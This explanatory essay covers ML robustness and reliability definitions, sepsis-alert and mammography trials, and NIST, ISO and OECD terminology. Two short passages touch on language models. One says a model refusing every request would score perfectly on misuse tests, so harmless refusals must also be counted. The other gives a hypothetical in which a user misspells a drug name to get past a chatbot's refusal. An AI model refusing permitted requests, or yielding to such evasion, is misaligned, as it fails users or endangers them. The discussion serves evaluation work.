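| Pictures | A: correct | B: correct | A: share of clean accuracy kept | B: share of clean accuracy kept |
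|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 84 | – | – |
| Altered by someone trying to pay less | 10 | 55 | 10% | 65% |
| Taken in fog | 72 | 66 | 75% | 79% |
| Taken with a new camera | 88 | 76 | 92% | 90% |

B is far more robust to cheats. In fog, A classifies more vehicles correctly, so it is more robust when measured by accuracy under perturbation. But B keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, falling from 84 to 66 while A falls from 96 to 72, so it is more robust by that ratio. With the new camera, A is ahead on both measures.

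The company should mostly look at the number correct, because a driver who gets the wrong bill will not care how well the classifier does in sunshine. The ratio is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how much harm the fog does, but it is a poor target by itself. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, define robustness separately from accuracy, and accept that a classifier which gives the same answer to everything is perfectly robust by their definition. On the toll road, such a classifier would call every vehicle a car. If the ten kinds were equally common, it would be right 10 times in 100 in any weather and keep 100% of its accuracy. Training can also produce such a classifier by accident. When Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training on networks that were too small, the networks ended up giving one fixed answer.

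Tibo and colleagues also show how the two measures combine. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean pictures, and fog changes its answer on 5% of them but never changes what the vehicle is, it must be right on at least 85% of the foggy pictures. Stability helps only when a classifier is usually right, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds that making a model more stable lowers its accuracy under perturbation when the model is wrong more than half the time.

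Papers also use the word "relative" for different scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich use it for the measure based on the increase in errors. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "relative robustness" for accuracy on the damaged data and "effective robustness" for the drop in accuracy. In its experiments, more accurate models tended to do better on relative robustness and worse on effective robustness, so a reader who mixed up the terms would draw the opposite conclusion.

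### One definition for all of them

Freiesleben and Grote meant their account of robustness, with its target, modifier, domain and tolerance, to cover all of these uses. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α, for every m in the domain,

where d measures how far the target has moved and α, the tolerance, is how far it may move. "Domain" here means the range of changes that count, not a subject area. For the software that sorted benefit claims, the domain would be the kinds of scan the office expects, rather than housing claims.

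| Meaning | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Box) | A procedure's answer | The true shape of the data | Departures that occur in practice | For the statistician to judge |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | Accuracy | Pixel values | Every change of up to 8 out of 255 | Not set |
| Corruption (Hendrycks and Dietterich) | Average accuracy | Image quality | 15 kinds of damage at five strengths | Not set |
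| Natural shift | Accuracy in use | Where, when and how the data arise | The places, people and equipment expected | Depends on the use |
| Certified (Cohen and colleagues) | The label of one image | Pixel values | Every change shorter than R | Zero |

The definition fits some of these kinds of robustness better than others. "For every m" suits adversarial and certified robustness, which concern the worst case. A corruption score is an average over 75 combinations of type and severity of damage, so a classifier can score well overall and still do very badly on images with snow. The definition fits this score only if the whole mixture of damage is treated as a single change. It also doesn't account for how likely each change is, which was Scher and Trügler's main concern.

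Its most useful part may be the tolerance, because the benchmarks leave it out. RobustBench ranks models, and ImageNet-C, the corruption test, scores them, but neither sets a passing score for any particular use. Freiesleben and Grote say the acceptable variation depends on the application, and would allow a clinical model to vary much less than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Scaramuzza's chatbot developers also lacked a threshold for what was good enough.

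Specifying the domain is also difficult. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for omitting rotations, shifts and partly hidden objects, all of which occur in real use. Carvalho, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues would instead change the target. Their *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that accuracy has no good theoretical basis as a measure of robustness to distribution shifts, and proposes a measure that does not need correct labels.

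### Whether robustness costs accuracy

When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 7.9 percentage points. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that such a loss may be unavoidable, and proved that it is unavoidable in an artificial example.

In their example, a classifier has to tell which of two classes an item belongs to. It has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues, each barely better than a coin toss. Each weak clue averages 0.03 in the direction of the right class, with a random standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak clues has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 toward the wrong class, a tiny change compared with the clue's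 natural variation, makes the mean wrong 99.9% of the time.

Could a cleverer classifier be both accurate and robust? Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier that is right 99% of the time can afford to be wrong in at most a fifth of these, so in the rest it has to trust the weak clues over the strong one. When an attacker reverses the weak clues in an ordinary case, the classifier sees the same disagreement, trusts the weak clues again, and is wrong. If the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, then its accuracy under attack is at most

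p/(1 − p) × δ,

which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

Real pictures may not be like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attacker can change each value by at most 0.031. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is always right, and stays right when every colour value changes by less than r, because the changed picture is still closer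 to its own class than to any other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the change the attacker is allowed.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent and blamed current training methods, which produce classifiers that do much worse on new images than on training images. Adding dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for two of the methods. But their proof relies on knowing every picture that could belong to each class, and developers have only a sample. Their measurements show that a test picture of a cat is far from every training picture of a dog, but not that it is any closer to the training pictures of cats. The result establishes that a robust and accurate classifier can exist for such data and leaves open how to train one.

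Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, networks may still get their accuracy from fragile clues, and will lose some of it when training removes those clues. The two papers disagree more about whether the loss is permanent than about whether it occurs.

So far, adversarial training has nearly always reduced clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Only two of the 184 models with a match did better than their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points. These figures are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related design rather than the same one. RobustBench also ranks models by accuracy under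 attack, which gave developers a reason to sacrifice clean accuracy. The gap has narrowed over time, but the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was still 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one.

Other kinds of robustness reduce accuracy less consistently. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a larger version of one network made fewer errors on both clean and damaged pictures. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) notes that robustness to wrong labels in the training data tends to go together with accuracy, and that even adversarial training can improve accuracy when there is little data. Robustness to natural shift can accompany either higher or lower accuracy. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on pictures from the same farms and badly on pictures from a beach. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026)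 explains that methods which discourage such shortcuts often lower accuracy on familiar data, because the shortcuts work there. A claim that robustness lowers accuracy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of robustness and the pictures used to measure accuracy.

### Language models

People now use "robustness" for language models in two main ways, one of which is robustness to rewording. A model that says ibuprofen is safe with a glass of wine should not say the opposite when someone asks the question in another order. Here the target is the answer, the modifier is the wording, and the domain is every phrasing with the same meaning. The domain is easier to check for images, because a computer can confirm that no pixel value has changed by more than 8. With sentences, someone has to judge whether the meaning is the same, since a small change such as "two tablets" to "ten tablets"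 ought to change the answer. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every phrasing, so testers need to check correctness as well as consistency. For AI agents, testers may also check robustness to faults in the tools the agents use.

The other use is resistance to misuse, where a robust model keeps refusing to help with something dangerous even when a user tries hard to get round the refusal. The target is now the refusal, and the domain is anything the user might write. Nobody can list every possible input or set a limit on how many there are, so a certificate like the one for images is much harder to obtain. Testers mostly try the methods they know, and a model that withstands those may still fail against one they have not thought of, just as CIFAR-10 networks did better against weak attacks than against strong ones. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on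 such a test, like the toll-road classifier that calls every vehicle a car, so testers must also count the harmless requests a model refuses.

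## Sepsis alerts, AI mammography and the test of safety and effectiveness

A system can be reliable and robust without helping anyone. Medical researchers sometimes test directly whether software helps, by giving it to the staff who treat some patients but not others, then comparing the patients' outcomes. They have done this for a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals use and for software that helps radiologists in Sweden read mammograms.

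The US legal standards for medical devices also depend on the effect on patients. Under section 860.7 of the FDA's regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if its use will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Both tests apply to the device's intended uses and conditions of use, when it comes with adequate directions and warnings.

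The legal definition of "safe" weighs a device's benefits against its risks, whereas safety engineers do not count benefits. A pump for a toxic cancer drug can meet the legal definition if it saves enough lives, while a nearly harmless device that does nothing can fail because it has no benefit to outweigh even a small risk. In practice, many devices reach the market as the Therac-25 did, because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. In 2016 Congress also exempted some software that advises clinicians. A hospital can therefore have a prediction tool that nobody has shown to be effective in the legal sense.

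### The first Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that uses a patient's records to score their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it.

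Hundreds of hospitals already had Epic's sepsis prediction model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it independently. The retrospective study covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

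Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, 66 involved sepsis. The model sent alerts in 181 stays, but only 22 of those patients had sepsis, and it missed the other 44 cases. Of the 22 patients it caught, 17 got antibiotics promptly anyway. The software might therefore have helped about 5 patients, or one for every 38 alerts.

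Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because software that never sent an alert would have classified about 93% of the stays correctly, compared with about 80% for the model.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that every health system has to set its own. It also said the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed. Those are the 5 in 1,000 above, so both sides accepted the number but disagreed about whether it justified the alerts. The objection about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms and more missed cases, but the AUC, which takes every threshold into account, was only 0.63.

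Differing definitions of sepsis probably explain more of the gap. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had relied only on billing codes, which are imprecise. The company and the hospital were therefore judging the model's reliability against different requirements.

A warning is also of little use once a doctor has noticed the problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the same model in 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model scored patients with sepsis higher than patients without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions,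 since a doctor who orders a blood culture or an antibiotic usually has an infection in mind. Testing the model only over whole stays would have made it seem fairly reliable.

The model wasn't very robust either. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which is a case of distribution shift.

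### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can now train the model on their own records. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

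Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version had higher AUCs at all four, 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered any of the usual sepsis tests or drugs, which largely answers the criticism from 2024.

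False alarms are still common. The table gives counts per 1,000 stays or visits. The version 2 counts are for thresholds that catch 60% of cases, and are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Per 1,000 stays or visits | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, MetroHealth in Cleveland, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 |
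| Caught | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Missed | 44 | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 159 | 160 | 40 |

The two Michigan columns are only roughly comparable because the later study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency visits. It also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, since Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, version 2 caught 42% of cases there rather than 60%, but an alert would have had very little time to help them.

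Hospitals can't copy one another's alert thresholds either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases.

The results also depend on whether the model is evaluated by patient or by individual prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86 when evaluated by patient. This method uses each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis begins, or in the whole stay if it never does, so it ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true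 one. They then simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. Local training may help a good deal, since Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions from locally trained versions.

Even the choice among accepted definitions of sepsis changes a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 of a sepsis prediction model at nine hospitals without showing clinicians its predictions. The model had AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions. Its highest AUC was not under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on.

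### Whether the alerts helped patients

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that measured whether patients were better off, which none of those studies did. The trial took place in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the alert as Epic's, and given the date it must have been version 1. Of the 598 patients in the trial, 285 were treated by staff who saw the alert, and a pharmacist was also notified. The rest received standard care.

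Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. The hospital did not use more antibiotics overall. The version with the poor scores therefore has randomised evidence of benefit, but the better one does not yet.

The weak model may have helped at MetroHealth because it was less weak there. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by two MetroHealth researchers that found an AUC of 0.77 for version 1 in an emergency department. The pharmacist may also account for much of the benefit, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the alert. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's own nursing director credits "people, process and technology working in concert". She also mentions that the trial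 ended early because the results were good. Trials that stop for this reason tend to exaggerate benefits.

In Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021), Tarabichi said that other researchers had tested the score in isolation, which is not how a hospital would use it. That seems right, but it also means that one hospital's success may not carry over to another with different staff and routines. A different alert, for septic shock, made no apparent difference to early treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, reports that hospitals switched this alert on in random order and that the two rates of early treatment were 39.0% and 38.9%.

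### A randomised trial of AI mammography

The Swedish trial was far larger. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then followed the women for two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

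| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it measures detection, which does not always help patients. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the standard group. The difference presumably consists of cancers in the standard group that nobody had found yet. Some of those would turn up at a later screening, and others might never cause any trouble. If the software had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing a single later diagnosis, the share found at screening would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. Most of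 the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening, and only a small part came from fewer later diagnoses.

Cancers that appear between screenings matter more directly, because they are often aggressive or advanced. They were the trial's main outcome. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, or 12% fewer. With so few cases, this ratio is uncertain. Its logarithm has a 95% confidence interval of approximately

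ln 0.88 ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93),

so the ratio itself could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with 35% fewer of these cancers or 18% more. For a 12% reduction to be statistically significant, the trial would have needed around 560,000 women.

But Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test only whether screening with AI is much worse than standard screening. They decided in advance to accept a rate of these cancers up to 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin.

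Whether the software is effective depends on what it is for. The trial is strong evidence that it saves radiologists' time without harming patients, and interim results showed a 44% cut in reading work. The evidence that it prevents advanced cancers is promising but much weaker. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers between screenings (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but differences of this size could be due to chance. The trial has not shown whether the software reduces deaths.

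It is also limited evidence of robustness. The researchers used one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

### When the model changes

The trial used Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). When the final results came out, the newest mammograms in the trial were three years old, and Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, had released later versions. A clinic that buys Transpara because of the trial will probably get a version that the trial did not test.

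An update can make software more accurate on average and still introduce errors that users don't expect. Suppose the old version misreads 50 scans in 1,000 and the new one misreads 40, but 30 of those 40 are scans that the old version read correctly. Radiologists who have learned where they can trust the old version will wrongly trust the new one on those 30. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) are concerned with this loss of earned trust. They use "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand why the same input now gets a different output. They propose notifying users only of changes that pass a set threshold, because clinicians notified of every update would soon stop reading the notices.

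Because version 2 of Epic's model is trained locally, two hospitals using it may have different models under the same name. A good result at one is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

As with a retrained image classifier, a reliability record belongs to one version of the model, though the old record still has some value if the change is small. Developers can quickly re-establish accuracy by running the new version on the same test cases, but they cannot so easily repeat two years of follow-up to re-establish effectiveness. This makes it tempting to treat accuracy as proof of effectiveness.

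Leaving a model unchanged is also risky, because distribution shift can degrade its performance. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the performance of an unchanged sepsis model, but they monitored it for less than six months.

The FDA handles planned updates through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

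The FDA has been less definite about what to measure once a device is in use. In September 2025 it published a *Request For Public Comment* on measuring AI devices' real-world performance. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, identifies the main concern as whether devices "remain safe and effective throughout their life cycle", and quotes the agency's interest in ways to detect "performance drift". According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA asked for suitable measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability. It therefore does not assume that one of them can stand in for the others. The request was for discussion only and proposed no new policy.

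### The presumption that AI works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst argue that policy debates tend to skip the question of whether a product works. They say policymakers, journalists and even critics of AI often accept vendors' claims without question and go straight to whether a system is fair or respects human values. Yet many systems in use fail at their basic task. They sort these failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after deployment (including a lack of robustness) and false or exaggerated claims. They also point out that existing law, such as consumer protection and product liability, covers many products that don't work.

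The first Epic model fits this argument well. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it thoroughly, and a fairness audit could have found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group alike. In the MetroHealth trial, however, the same model seems to have helped patients. Such a tool may work in some hospitals and not in others, so each hospital has to ask whether it works for its own staff and patients.

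People who presumed that the mammography software worked would have been right, at least about its effect on workload. That does not refute Raji and colleagues, who never claimed that all AI fails. Because they chose mostly examples of failure, those examples cannot show how common failure is. Their argument is better read as being about who has to prove that a system works, and when.

If a regulator required a trial of 100,000 women for every update, radiologists would be using old software for years. Smaller trials can answer some of the questions much sooner. MetroHealth needed five months and 598 patients to find out whether its sepsis alert got antibiotics to people faster, and other hospitals could run a similar trial before switching an alert on for everyone.

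## How NIST, ISO and the OECD define and order the three terms

A trial like the Swedish one tests a single product for a single purpose, but standards bodies and governments need much more general definitions, which must fit a sepsis alert, a chatbot and a toll camera equally well. Three sets of texts are widely used. The first two are NIST's framework for managing the risks of AI and the vocabularies and quality models of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that publish jointly on computing. The third is a set of principles from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. These texts borrow definitions from one another, yet they arrange reliability, robustness and accountability in incompatible ways.

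### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the framework that defines the terms, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box at the side because it relates to all the others.

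The base includes four definitions. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. This is close to effectiveness, but only if the requirements include the benefit to the user. The definition of reliability is almost the same as the one used so far, but adds "without failure". Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances".

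The definition of robustness in NIST's framework is much looser than the one Freiesleben and Grote proposed. It doesn't specify which circumstances count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. NIST widens it to cover unanticipated uses, and adds that a robust system should minimise harm to people in an unexpected setting. Safety engineers would call this last requirement safety, which has its own heading in the framework.

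NIST mostly treats deliberate attacks separately from robustness, listing adversarial examples as a common concern under "secure and resilient". Researchers who study image classifiers count both a foggy photograph and a maliciously altered one as tests of robustness, but NIST's framework puts them under different headings.

NIST doesn't define accountability in this chapter. It states that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability "presupposes transparency", then defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Most of what follows is also about information, such as where the training data came from and who made the design and deployment decisions. A company that followed this advice would have traceability, but not accountability in the working sense.

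The framework also leaves the choice of measures and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. That is reasonable for a document meant for every industry, but a company can't tell from the framework alone whether its system is reliable enough.

By early December 2026, NIST had not published a revision of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those removals would not affect the definitions of reliability and robustness, although NIST may change more than it was told to. The framework's web page also announces an April 2026 plan for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

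The name of the technology has changed faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last edited in September 2026, uses the new term in its heading but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

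### The vocabulary behind it

NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary (TS 5723). The vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way" and lists its characteristics alphabetically, from accountability to usability, without ranking them or treating any as part of another.

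The committee drew these definitions from existing standards. Where fields used a word differently, it sometimes kept more than one definition. Reliability, for example, has two entries, and NIST quoted one of them.

Accountability has a single entry, "state of being accountable", followed by three notes. The notes tie it to a responsibility allocated by regulation, agreement or delegation. They include the engineers' meaning, traceability, which applies to systems and comes from a 1989 standard on network security. They also include the wider meaning used in governance, an obligation to account for one's activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results.

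ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary of AI terms, is another shared source. TS 5723 takes its definition of controllability from it, and NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from it and from the OECD's principles.

NIST has also compiled a glossary to make people aware of the several meanings in use, rather than to declare one of them correct (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Of the 511 terms it defined by March 2023, 218 had at least two definitions.

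### Robustness as a part of reliability

ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, arranges the terms in a hierarchy. It extends the general software quality model, which divides each main characteristic into several sub-characteristics. The first edition appeared in June 2023, and the European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024).

The model adds robustness to the general list as part of reliability. Bertrand Meyer also treated robustness as part of reliability for conventional software, while TS 5723 lists the two separately. Accountability is part of security in this model and means traceability, as it does in the general software model.

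The second edition is still a draft, so the 2023 edition remains current. National standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026. ISO listed it as under development in June 2026, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date.

The draft of ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025) would change what a robust system has to maintain from its level of performance, as in the first edition (2023), to its level of "functional correctness", which means giving correct results with the precision needed. If a chatbot gives correct answers on a busy evening but takes two minutes over each one, a tester could call that a failure of robustness under the 2023 wording, because speed is a kind of performance, but not under the new wording.

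Both editions require this in all circumstances, which no tester could confirm. The definition is usable only because it describes robustness as a matter of degree. The draft notes that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. Like NIST's definition, this one leaves testers to choose the circumstances.

The draft also adds a model for AI services. One of its characteristics is "traceability", the degree to which a service's outcomes can be traced "to or from the user needs". This has little to do with records of who did what. A company could log every answer its chatbot gave and still do badly on this measure if nobody could say which user need a given feature served.

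Accountability appears twice in the draft. It is still a part of security, but it is also listed with fairness and respect for the rule of law among the things that help to reduce societal and ethical risks. In that list it presumably has the governance meaning.

### What the OECD moved in 2024

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. One of its five principles covers robustness, security and safety, and another covers accountability, but none mentions reliability. Under the robustness principle, AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. NIST and ISO use "reliability" to mean working properly in normal use, so the OECD in effect treats reliability as part of robustness, the reverse of the order in ISO/IEC 25059.

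The OECD's list of conditions is also the most useful of the three. It is broad, but because it includes the word "foreseeable", a company can check what its users are likely to do, and a critic can later argue that the company should have anticipated what they did.

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024.

| Principle | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, security and safety | Systems function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk | Adds unreasonable security risks |
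| | Developers and operators ensure traceability | Moved to accountability |
| | They manage risks throughout the system's life | Moved to accountability |
| | – | People can override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
| Accountability | Developers and operators answer for proper functioning and for respecting the other principles | Adds traceability and risk management |

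Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, describes the move of traceability and risk management to the accountability principle as the main relocation in the revision. The OECD explains the move only briefly, calling accountability "the most appropriate principle for these concepts".

Moving traceability from robustness to accountability changes the purpose of the records more than their contents. The 2019 text already called for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that people could analyse a system's results and respond to inquiries. The records looked like a tool for engineers to find faults when they came under robustness, whereas under accountability a company needs them to answer for what it did. The audit trail that the Therac-25's users asked for could have served both purposes.

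Even the OECD's own website is not fully up to date. In June 2026, the OECD's commentary page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* still presented traceability as one of two ways to keep systems robust, safe and secure.

### A chatbot that fails on misspelt questions

A hypothetical failure shows how much the arrangement of the three terms matters. A company offers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It correctly answers 96 of 100 well-spelt questions but only 60 of 100 that contain a misspelling. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can also take "ibuprofin", and the chatbot says she can. If she had spelt ibuprofen correctly, it would have warned her that the combination can cause serious bleeding.

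| Text | Where the failure belongs | What the company should do about it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Valid and reliable; also safe, since the answer endangers her health | Test on realistic questions, keep monitoring, and involve people where the system can't catch its own errors |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Reliability if the given conditions include misspellings, otherwise robustness | Nothing, since it is only a vocabulary |
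| ISO/IEC 25059, draft | Robustness, and therefore reliability | Meet whatever level a buyer or the company itself has specified |
| OECD, 2019 | Robustness, security and safety | Make it function appropriately, keep records and manage the risk |
| OECD, 2024 | Robustness, security and safety | Make it function appropriately and be able to override, repair or withdraw it; keep records and manage the risk as part of accountability |

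Under NIST's definitions, whether a chatbot that answers misspelt questions badly is unreliable or only lacks robustness depends on whether misspelling is part of expected use. If ill people use the chatbot on their phones, misspelling is expected, so the company can't claim that the chatbot is reliable and only lacks robustness. It could claim this if it had promised good answers only to correctly spelt questions.

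Its published accuracy would be misleading too. Suppose pharmacists typed all the test questions and spelt every drug correctly. The company would report 96%. If 30% of real questions contain a misspelling, the true figure is

0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 60% = 85.2%.

NIST says developers should measure accuracy on test sets that represent expected use, and may report results separately for different segments of the data. Either practice would have exposed the problem before the woman asked her question.

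ISO/IEC 25059 would divide the errors differently. The 4 wrong answers in 100 to well-spelt questions count most directly against functional correctness, which the model places under "functional suitability", a main characteristic separate from reliability. The drop from 96 to 60 counts against robustness, and so against reliability. NIST describes reliability as a goal of overall correctness in expected use, which would include both. Two auditors could therefore correctly report different levels of reliability for the same chatbot.

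The cause of a misspelling can also matter. If someone deliberately misspells a drug's name to get round the chatbot's refusal to discuss lethal doses, the failure is partly one of security in NIST's framework. The engineers might fix both problems with the same change, perhaps a spelling corrector, but if a company has separate safety and security teams, each could easily think the other is responsible.

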